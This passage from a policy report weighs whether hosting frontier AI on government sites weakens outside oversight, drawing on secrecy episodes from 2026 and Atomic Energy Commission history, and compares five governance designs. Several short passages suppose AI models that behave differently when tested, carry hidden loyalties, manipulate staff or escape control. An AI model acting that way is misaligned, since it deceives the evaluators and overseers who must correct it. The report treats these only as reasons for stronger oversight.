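The risk from state hosting therefore depends heavily on how much control the company keeps. If soldiers control access to the site while the company controls the training and the encryption keys, a plotter on either side needs help from the other. If the government also owned the chips, directed the research and closed the rival laboratories, its leaders could take any of the three routes from a single site without outside help.

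## Whether state hosting weakens outside oversight

People outside a secure site can restrain those who run it only if they can find out what happens there. Critics of state hosting argue that a security perimeter would shut out the evaluators, regulators, judges, journalists and outspoken employees who now scrutinise frontier developers. They are concerned about mistakes as well as abuses, since outsiders sometimes notice dangers that a developer's own staff have missed or played down.

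### Evaluators and regulators

Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research test some models before release, usually over the internet, and publish much of what they find. They need the developer's permission, so they could already lose access. If a developer moved an unreleased model onto an isolated network, evaluators would have to travel to the site and would probably need security clearances. Once the developer released the model, anyone could test it as a customer, wherever the chips were.

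Evaluators might also lose the right to publish. A 2009 executive order lets US officials classify information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, if its release could damage national security. Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can seldom check whether they have. A company's own research normally falls outside these rules, and leasing a hall on a base wouldn't obviously change that. A contract to do the research for the government would bring it under the rules, and an agreement that let officials control who sees the results might do so too.

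California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not reach that threshold. The law also lets companies black out passages to protect national security.

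These duties apply to the company itself, so moving its chips to a base wouldn't end them. It is less certain that the law would still protect employees who report dangers. Some bases are federal enclaves, where the state has given up its jurisdiction. State laws passed after that generally don't apply there unless Congress allows them, and courts have thrown out many employment claims by people who worked on such land. A state also can't regulate the federal government's own operations without Congress's consent, so far less of the law would apply to a project run by the government than to a company renting space.

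The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A model trained at an American military base and sold in Europe would still fall under the act, and the European Commission could demand documents and access for testing. But the US government might forbid the company to comply, and the company would then have to risk prosecution in the US or give up the European market. The Commission would have no power over a model that the US government kept for itself.

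### Courts, journalists and staff

Lawsuits force companies and officials to produce evidence. In the case over the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, Judge Lin could see that the memorandum justifying the ban was dated after its announcement. In a dispute over a classified project, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when its disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. Three widows had sued over the crash of a military aircraft, and the Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without showing it to a judge. When the Air Force declassified the report decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained very little about the secret equipment on board. The government can also use the privilege in suits between private parties, so a developer's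 customers or employees could lose a case against the company because evidence was withheld, whether or not the company's compute is on a base.

State hosting would help journalists in one respect. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public a right to government records but not to a company's, and a state site would produce many government records. But the act exempts classified information (Exemption 1), information that another statute protects (Exemption 3), confidential business information (Exemption 4) and internal deliberations (Exemption 5), and the government could invoke all four for an AI project on a base. Requests are also slow, even at agencies with few military secrets. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports an average of 171 days for a simple request to the Department of Education. The Defense Department has refused to disclose how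 its senior officials use generative AI, and a nonprofit newsroom, The War Horse, is suing it for the records, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026).

Employees with clearances have much less freedom to speak out. They may take a complaint about classified work to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. If they take it to a newspaper, they can go to prison under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a proper complaint, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have mostly refused to review whether a revocation was justified. An engineer who loses a clearance can no longer enter the site and so loses the job.

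### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, made the best-known case against this kind of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He assumes that somebody may well build artificial general intelligence before 2030, and that its developer will by default hide it for months while using it to speed up research on even stronger systems. During that time, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the systems were trustworthy. An even smaller group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

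Kokotajlo concludes from this that secrecy is unsafe, because such a small group is likely to overlook or dismiss signs that the systems are escaping control. He also considers it unethical, because the same people would hold enormous power without anyone else's consent.

The safety conclusion depends on how much additional reviewers would find. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 2% chance of noticing a subtle flaw in the evidence that a model is safe. Thirty reviewers would have a 1 − 0.98³⁰ chance of catching it, or about 45%. With 130 reviewers the chance is 93%, and with 500 it is practically certain. These numbers are invented. Colleagues who share an employer, a deadline and assumptions are also far from independent, so thirty insiders would probably do worse than 45%. An individual outsider might also do worse than an individual insider, because a published report shows less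 than direct access to the model would.

The main objection to openness is that it helps rivals. Kokotajlo used to hold this view, fearing that openness would intensify the race and favour developers who cut corners on safety, and he still gives it some weight. Developers could partly address the objection by publishing only some information. In a 2024 Time article, he and the policy writer Dean Ball asked developers to disclose what their models can do, what goals they train them towards and why they consider them safe, none of which requires releasing weights or training methods. But news of a capability can still alarm a rival government or show its scientists what is possible.

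Others doubt the second premise, because a secret known to dozens of ambitious engineers may not last for months. A leak is more plausible in San Francisco, though, than on a base where leaking is a serious crime. The argument also applies to secrecy in general, including at a private laboratory that hides a model from everyone, and a state-hosted project could address most of it by publishing its test results. It therefore counts against state hosting only if hosting leads to more secrecy.

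### The unpublished testing framework

The US government was already secretive about frontier AI in 2026, when the models were still in commercial data centres. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that, as of September 10, the White House still had not published its framework for testing models before release. Conner pointed out in October that the public did not know which models the framework covered.

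Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the administration's AI testing framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) objects in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch chooses who may release and use AI models without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

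Officials answered on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. One record is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release, and officials said these names came from confidential customer lists. For the framework's legal basis, officials cited a draft executive order, which they also withheld. The final order is public, so the legal basis is clearer than Protect Democracy suggests.

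Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the framework specifies how well a model must hack before the government intervenes, a foreign intelligence service would want that information. But the procedure for appealing a decision seems unlikely to help China. Using Exemption 5 is also questionable, because the Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use it to hide rules they apply. The administration might answer that a voluntary framework contains no rules. No court had ruled on any of this by early November.

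In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures while members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

The AI testing centre at the Commerce Department, the government's main public source of test results, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House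 office, which raised doubts about their independence.

### The NSA's review and the pause in cryptography research

In early December it emerged that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than anyone had disclosed, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, according to Axios's VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and couldn't establish why officials keep it hidden. Outsiders don't know which models were involved or what was wrong with them.

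The same article says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the testing centre, in conversations that began in the summer, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics needed to break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had, but sources told Reuters that all three did, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The Reuters story, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), also says the NSA is considering rules under which people in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptography research and the agency would get the first look at any significant finding. Reuters couldn't determine whether the rules would be compulsory.

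The case for secrecy in this episode is strong. Banks and governments can't replace their encryption quickly, and merely naming the weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look. For the same reason, researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing. Intelligence officials also feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", and OpenAI's Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such research and when.

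The government also didn't keep everything secret for long. On December 2 it publicly urged a faster move to newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the newer standards don't share them. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

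Critics object that secrecy won't stop others from making the same discoveries. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", the security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's delay at nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Another warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the US government classified it. Secrecy has also left the public unsure how worried to be. On December 2, three federal agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out. Independent cryptographers can't settle the matter without knowing the algorithm.

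The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Its record is mixed. In the 1970s it secretly helped strengthen a new American encryption standard against an attack that academics didn't discover until years later, but it also pressed for a shorter key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. In 2014 the US standards agency withdrew its support for a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions of a back door.

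It is easy to defend hiding the method of attack for some months, but much harder to defend hiding that the NSA reviews unreleased models, since China would learn very little from a yearly count of the models the agency had held back.

None of this required state hosting. But the NSA had to ask the companies to pause, and they remained free to disagree in public. In their joint statement, the companies endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. On a classified project, their staff would probably have needed official permission to publish this.

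### Secrecy at the Atomic Energy Commission

The US government ran the Manhattan Project in secret, with hardly any outside oversight. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about the project's factories but dropped the inquiry at the war secretary's request. He learned the details only after becoming president.

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over the programme in 1947. By law, almost all information about making atomic weapons and their fuel was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. No such law exists for AI. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety.

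Congress also created a powerful overseer, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Committee members and staff could see secret weapons information, and, unlike most joint committees, it could write legislation.

This access sometimes led to important changes. In 1960 members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, and were alarmed that little prevented an ally's pilot or an intruder from using American nuclear weapons. They pressed for electronic locks, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe. Journalists could not have done this because they couldn't get near the weapons, and the legislators might not have managed it without a physicist who knew how the bombs worked.

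In other areas the committee saw or asked for too little. In 1949 its chairman, Brien McMahon, complained that Congress didn't know how many atomic bombs the country had. In 1965 the commission's experts updated a study of reactor accidents and found that the worst case could kill about 45,000 people, more than ten times the earlier estimate. The commission told the committee in general terms that the damage could be greater, and kept the study from the public until 1973. The study contained no weapons secrets, but it would have embarrassed an industry that the commission and the committee both wanted to grow.

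The commission also used secrecy to protect itself. In a 1947 memorandum, it instructed staff to classify documents on experiments with human subjects if they might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The government opened many of these records only in the 1990s.

Outsiders did more to expose the problems with reactor safety. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the commission, questioned the agency's experts and revealed that several doubted the emergency cooling systems. Congress split the commission in 1974, giving responsibility for safety to a separate regulator, and abolished the joint committee three years later.

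An AI project does not have to repeat this history, especially if the government only guards the building. The White House already promotes American AI and judges its safety, and the danger would be greater if the same officials also hosted it.

### How far cleared overseers can replace public ones

Supporters of state hosting reply that companies also keep secrets, which outsiders have no right to see. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company's exit agreement would have barred him from criticising it, and he expected that if he refused to sign, he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the clause after journalists reported it. Government bodies answer to inspectors general, congressional auditors and intelligence committees, all of whom can see classified records, and officials who lie to Congress commit a crime. State hosting could give some overseers a better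 view of a frontier model than anyone outside the company has today.

Inspectors general have found serious faults. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general identified 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's secret applications to wiretap a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The judges who approved the wiretaps had not caught these errors, and journalists could not have seen the full files.

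The president can dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but didn't reinstate them.

The intelligence committees have a different weakness, which is that their members may learn of a problem but be unable to disclose it. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans but couldn't legally say so. Three months later, newspapers revealed the programme using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, but Clapper was never prosecuted for his answer. A secret court had repeatedly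 approved the programme. In 2015 an appeals court, which heard arguments from both sides in public, ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended it that year.

Cleared overseers of a frontier AI project would also need skills that lawyers and accountants rarely have. They would have to read training logs, examine a model's internal workings for hidden loyalties, and design tests for models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. They would need security engineers to check who had copied or altered the weights, and cryptographers and biologists to judge the most dangerous capabilities. They would need direct access to the weights, and their own chips for running experiments, because the project's managers could choose what to include in a briefing. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given it scientific advice. VandeHei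 considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff to test top models thoroughly. If so, the agency best able to check a state-hosted project would be part of the same executive branch as the project, and probably one of the project's main users.

*When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight of frontier AI now that it has become a strategic asset. Reviewers can hold security clearances and still be independent. In the invented example above, adding 100 cleared reviewers to 30 insiders would raise the chance of catching a flaw from 45% to 93%, as long as the reviewers were competent and didn't share the insiders' assumptions. A well-staffed body could therefore do much of the safety work that outside evaluators do. But it would be a poor substitute for journalists and open courts, because it couldn't make officials answer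 to voters for ignoring its advice.

Regulation of private sites can bring much of the same secrecy, as the events of 2026 show, so state hosting accounts for only part of the loss of outside oversight. It would also keep outsiders off the site, require more staff to hold clearances, and perhaps weaken legal protection for people who complain. These effects would be small for models that the public can use and test, but large for an unreleased model doing its developer's research. Outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine such a model, and it is the kind that supporters of state hosting most want to house in secured facilities.

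## Arrangements meant to keep the security and limit the risks

Five arrangements are meant to protect unreleased models from theft and to keep checks on the models' operators. Some involve several organisations that limit one another, while others rely on written rules to limit a single project.

### Private sites with state guards

In the design closest to present practice, companies stay in their own buildings, while the government sets binding security rules, inspects and guards the sites, and passes secret warnings to cleared staff. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such rules could tighten in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and describe their defences. Later they would have to get a risk assessment approved before a run, meet fixed security standards and admit inspectors. A company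 that refused could not buy advanced chips in large numbers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes rules for six layers, from chips to physical access and geopolitics, to close gaps between technical standards, company policies and national law.

Britain already uses armed police to guard some private sites. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary protects nuclear power stations run by the French company EDF, and the operators pay for it. Its officers are civilian police, so unlike soldiers, they would not be lawful targets in a war.

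Belfield expects sealed rooms, bans on ordinary office software and intrusive vetting to make staff harder to recruit and keep. US law also forbids employers from turning away non-citizens unless the government requires it. Belfield therefore expects companies to adopt the top security levels only if the government makes their competitors do so too, which is a good argument for binding rules.

Delay would be expensive as well. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a three-month wait for an inspector would cost roughly $125 million, so a government that wanted companies to cooperate would need plenty of inspectors.

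The weakest part of Belfield's scheme is that it relies on counting compute. Belfield assumed that frontier training would keep needing far larger clusters, perhaps tens of millions of H100s by 2030, and conceded that the proposals would make much less sense otherwise. Most Claude models released in 2026 fell below Belfield's threshold of 10^26 operations. Rules based on a model's capabilities would cover more of the models worth stealing. Officials could still abuse their power to close a site, as they could under any strict licensing system.

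### Several state-secured sites with different operators

Three companies could each lease a hall on a different base, keep control of their own training and store an encrypted backup at another company's site. This would be fairly easy to start because the Army is seeking tenants at nine bases, and RAND researchers have recommended dispersed data centres. However, nobody has published a plan for companies to hold each other's backups, and a company might not trust a competitor with its backup even if the competitor had no key.

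Splitting one training run among distant data centres would waste computing time, on top of the cost of securing each site. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when split this way. Companies that trained separate models would avoid this delay, but they would repeat many of each other's experiments.

The market might support several operators. Hadshar and Davidson point out in a Forethought essay that a second project can pay for itself if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. If training costs $10 billion and customers will spend $25 billion, two companies that split the market equally would each receive $12.5 billion in revenue, but they would also race each other. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central body could approve the training of any much more capable system, but this would give one office a veto over every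 laboratory.

The design could fail even if no company did anything wrong. A single budget dispute or security order could stop work at all three bases, and the same commander-in-chief would control access to them all.

### A state site governed by statute

A centralised project has no domestic rivals to restrain it, so its safeguards have to come from law and internal procedure. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the most detailed proposal for these safeguards but takes no position on whether the United States should create such a project.

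Congress would pass a law creating a civilian board of technical experts that could block training runs and risky uses of a model inside the project. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can reject them, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding.

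The project would stop at four kinds of checkpoint: before pretraining, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or computing power. At each one, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run through a single duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. These rules would limit how much a saboteur could delay the project by pretending to be worried. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the site would have no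 outside connection.

Staff would report on a model's abilities at regular intervals, each time computing power or efficiency rose by a set amount, and whenever the model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go out on a system modelled on CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 for intelligence emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous and have a representative argue for them before a panel. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, because current law requires a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove for AI.

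A special inspector general would audit the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps these roles separate because people who manage a risk have reasons to underestimate it. The board would also limit how far AI systems could speed up the project's research. If AI made the research thirty times faster, human reviewers might need thirty times as many hours to keep up.

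A division separate from the developers would track China's progress, so that developers could not exaggerate it to justify moving faster. A national laboratory would work on ways to verify a treaty limiting AI. The project would also have a plan in case its own people attempted a coup, including emergency shutdowns and perhaps military intervention, though intervention would be little help if the plotter commanded the army.

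Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from the paper's scope, and the board would judge technical safety, not how the government used its models. A statute meant to protect access would have to go further. It could require officials to publish their criteria, decide within a fixed time and give refused applicants written reasons. Judges could review refusals based on secret evidence. The US foreign intelligence court is a partial model, because since 2015 it has been able to hear outside lawyers with security clearances who argue against the government.

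The main drawback is delay, which Hastings-Woodhouse openly accepts. The project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can write a convincing safety case for it, so long pauses are likely. A government that had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to overrule the board or appoint a more agreeable one.

### A public laboratory beside the private ones

A government could build its own AI capacity while leaving private laboratories in business. Sitaraman and Pascal made an early case for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), which proposes public data centres, publicly trained models and many more technical experts on the government payroll. The government would then have an alternative if a supplier raised its prices or refused to cooperate, and its staff could better judge contractors' work. Public researchers could also study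 safety without having to earn a return.

They combine this with rules that the United States once applied to railways. Railways could not own the companies whose coal they carried, because they would have favoured their own. Similar rules could separate chip makers, cloud companies and model developers, and require each to serve customers without favouritism. Such a rule might have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut its access to Claude, but it wouldn't stop a Commerce Department order like the one in June 2026.

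Sitaraman and Pascal judged existing efforts too small and too dependent on private suppliers. The Energy Department had requested $455 million for an AI programme called FASST. The 25,000-chip cluster described earlier would cost roughly $1 billion including its building, so a public frontier model is more feasible than it seemed in 2024. The government would still lack the private laboratories' methods and have trouble matching their salaries.

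Technology executives have objected that such rules would weaken American companies and help China. Sitaraman and Pascal respond by citing Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which was then a closely regulated telephone monopoly. The example shows that regulation and invention can coexist, but it offers little evidence about whether a public laboratory can keep up with several fast private ones.

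They expect Congress, courts and journalists to watch public AI more closely than private AI, yet they want the most dangerous systems to appear first in a closed, classified facility, where courts and journalists would see very little. They acknowledge the government's history of abusive surveillance and call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Without these safeguards, a public laboratory could give the executive branch its own obedient models.

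### Hosting shared with allies

Belfield's paper covers four institutions, including the domestic rules described above. An International AI Agency would set common safeguards and inspect compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries the agency had not certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership.

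Belfield compares this allied project with a private project and an American national one. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resisting misuse, but last for feasibility. The national project ranks first for security, followed by the allied one. The private project ranks first only for feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, and they depend on allies having real influence.

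The allies would have limited influence, because the cluster would be in the United States under American security and Washington would probably make the final decisions after consulting them. They could complain or withdraw. Withdrawal would be a serious threat from the Netherlands, which supplies chip-making machines, or Taiwan, which supplies chips, but Belfield notes that Taiwan and other Asian allies also rely on American military protection. It would still be harder to organise an abuse in secret, because the partners would expect to know when a training run began and how much compute it used.

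Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues for more formal power-sharing, on the assumption that the first project to build AGI might dominate the world. Democracies would hold fixed, weighted votes, so that no government could take control alone or gain votes by rapidly increasing its population. The arrangement would expire after some years, and the members would renegotiate it. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began with a temporary agreement of this kind in 1964, under which the American member held about 61% of the shares. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped any member at 40% of the votes. Countries left outside an AI project might steal its weights or attack it, so the paper recommends giving them major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

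Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a much looser coalition. Companies would build data centres in many democracies, with no formal structure and no requirement to agree on all AI policy. The United States could give members easier access to advanced chips if they agreed to shared rules, for instance on data centre security. Hosts would gain some leverage, since even a country with a few per cent of the world's compute could do real harm by taking it offline. That leverage could restrain the United States, but it would also let each host interrupt other members' services.

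Such a network would survive the loss of any one site, but every foreign site that serves a model needs a copy of the weights. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended secure data centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues support continued cooperation with the Gulf states but warn against relying on them too heavily, citing the Iranian strikes and the states' ties to China. Joint public projects can also be slow. According to the Carnegie study, the European Union's "gigafactories", with around 100,000 chips each, will take far longer than commercial sites because of lengthy consultation and planning.

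### What makes a rule hard to drop

Hadshar and Davidson object to relying on rules in a merged project because policies are "easier to go back on" than rivalry, which a company can't simply cancel. This objection applies to every written safeguard. They also ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving one of the reasons listed in the law. The decision overturned a precedent from 1935 (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The case didn't concern AI, but a board that could halt training runs would probably count as part of the executive too. If so, a president who disliked its vote could replace its members.

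Congress could put the inspectors under its own auditor, the comptroller general, who serves a fifteen-year term and whom the president can't dismiss. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that Congress can't give the comptroller general executive powers, because Congress can remove that official. American law therefore makes it hard to create an overseer whom the president can't dismiss and who can also stop the project. A statute could divide the job. An auditor protected from the president would inspect and report, and a court could order a halt if someone with the right to sue did so.

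A check lasts longer if several independent bodies must agree before anyone can drop it. If one body can drop it alone and has a 10% chance of doing so each year, the check has a 35% chance of surviving ten years (0.9¹⁰). If two bodies must agree to drop it, and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing in any year, the chance of survival is about 90% (0.99¹⁰). The bodies are much less independent when one party controls both.

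Congress can also set a project's powers to expire unless lawmakers renew them, so that a deadlock ends the powers but leaves the safeguards in place. In 2020, a surveillance power to obtain business records lapsed because Congress and the president couldn't agree on its renewal. Expiry dates could also apply to a state site's budget and its authority to train new models.

Some checks can be technical. The software that unlocks stored weights could require keys from three of five holders, such as the company, the site's operator, a court, a congressional auditor and an ally. This would protect stored copies better than a model already running, whose weights the operator might extract from the chips. Engineers could also design chips that stop working without a regularly renewed licence, but whoever issued the licences could then shut the chips down. Hastings-Woodhouse cites estimates ranging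 from eighteen months of intensive work for a prototype to several years for wide use.

The competitors that Hadshar and Davidson rely on could disappear too, because Belfield's partnership might eventually become the only buyer of the newest chips. Hadshar and Davidson suggest compromises, such as limiting a central project to pretraining and safety testing and making it share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Another is to make a leading laboratory sell rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would preserve competition, but each sale would create another copy to protect. Both requirements would themselves be policies that could be reversed, although the companies that benefited would have the money and motive to defend them in court.

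### The five designs compared

The table assumes that governments adopt each design's rules and pay for them. Entries marked with an asterisk are based on judgement, and the others follow from the design itself or from events in 2026. In the column on exposure to attack, a lower rating is better.

| Design | Protection of weights | Exposure to attack | Resilience | Fair access | Limits on the executive | Outside oversight |
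|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private sites with state rules and guards | Strong* | Medium* | Strong* | Weak | Medium* | Medium* |
| Several state-secured sites | Strong* | Medium* | Medium* | Weak* | Weak* | Weak* |
| One state site under a statute | Strong* | High* | Weak | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* |
| Public laboratory beside private ones | No change at private sites | Medium* | Strong* | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* |
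| Joint hosting by allies | Medium* | High for one site, medium for a network* | Weak for one site, strong for a network* | Medium* | Medium* | Medium* |

The first three designs get the same rating for protecting weights because most of the measures that stop thieves work equally well on private and government land. "Strong" means close to the best anyone can now build, though a determined state could still breach it. Allied hosting gets a lower rating because more governments would have access, or more countries would hold copies.

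A single state site is the most exposed to attack because destroying it would do the most damage. Several guarded sites would be less tempting, but they would still be near other military targets. Private sites avoid that problem and are more resilient because they have separate owners, but their air defences are weaker.

Private sites rate as weak on fair access because security rules alone wouldn't stop officials from influencing who gets a model, as they did in 2026. A statute with published criteria and court review could do better, so a single state site with such a law rates higher than several sites without one. The state site's ratings for limits on the executive and outside oversight also depend on the statute, and all three ratings would fall if a president could replace the board or ignore its decisions. Congress could apply the same access rules and court review to private sites,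 so companies could gain much of this protection without moving their chips.
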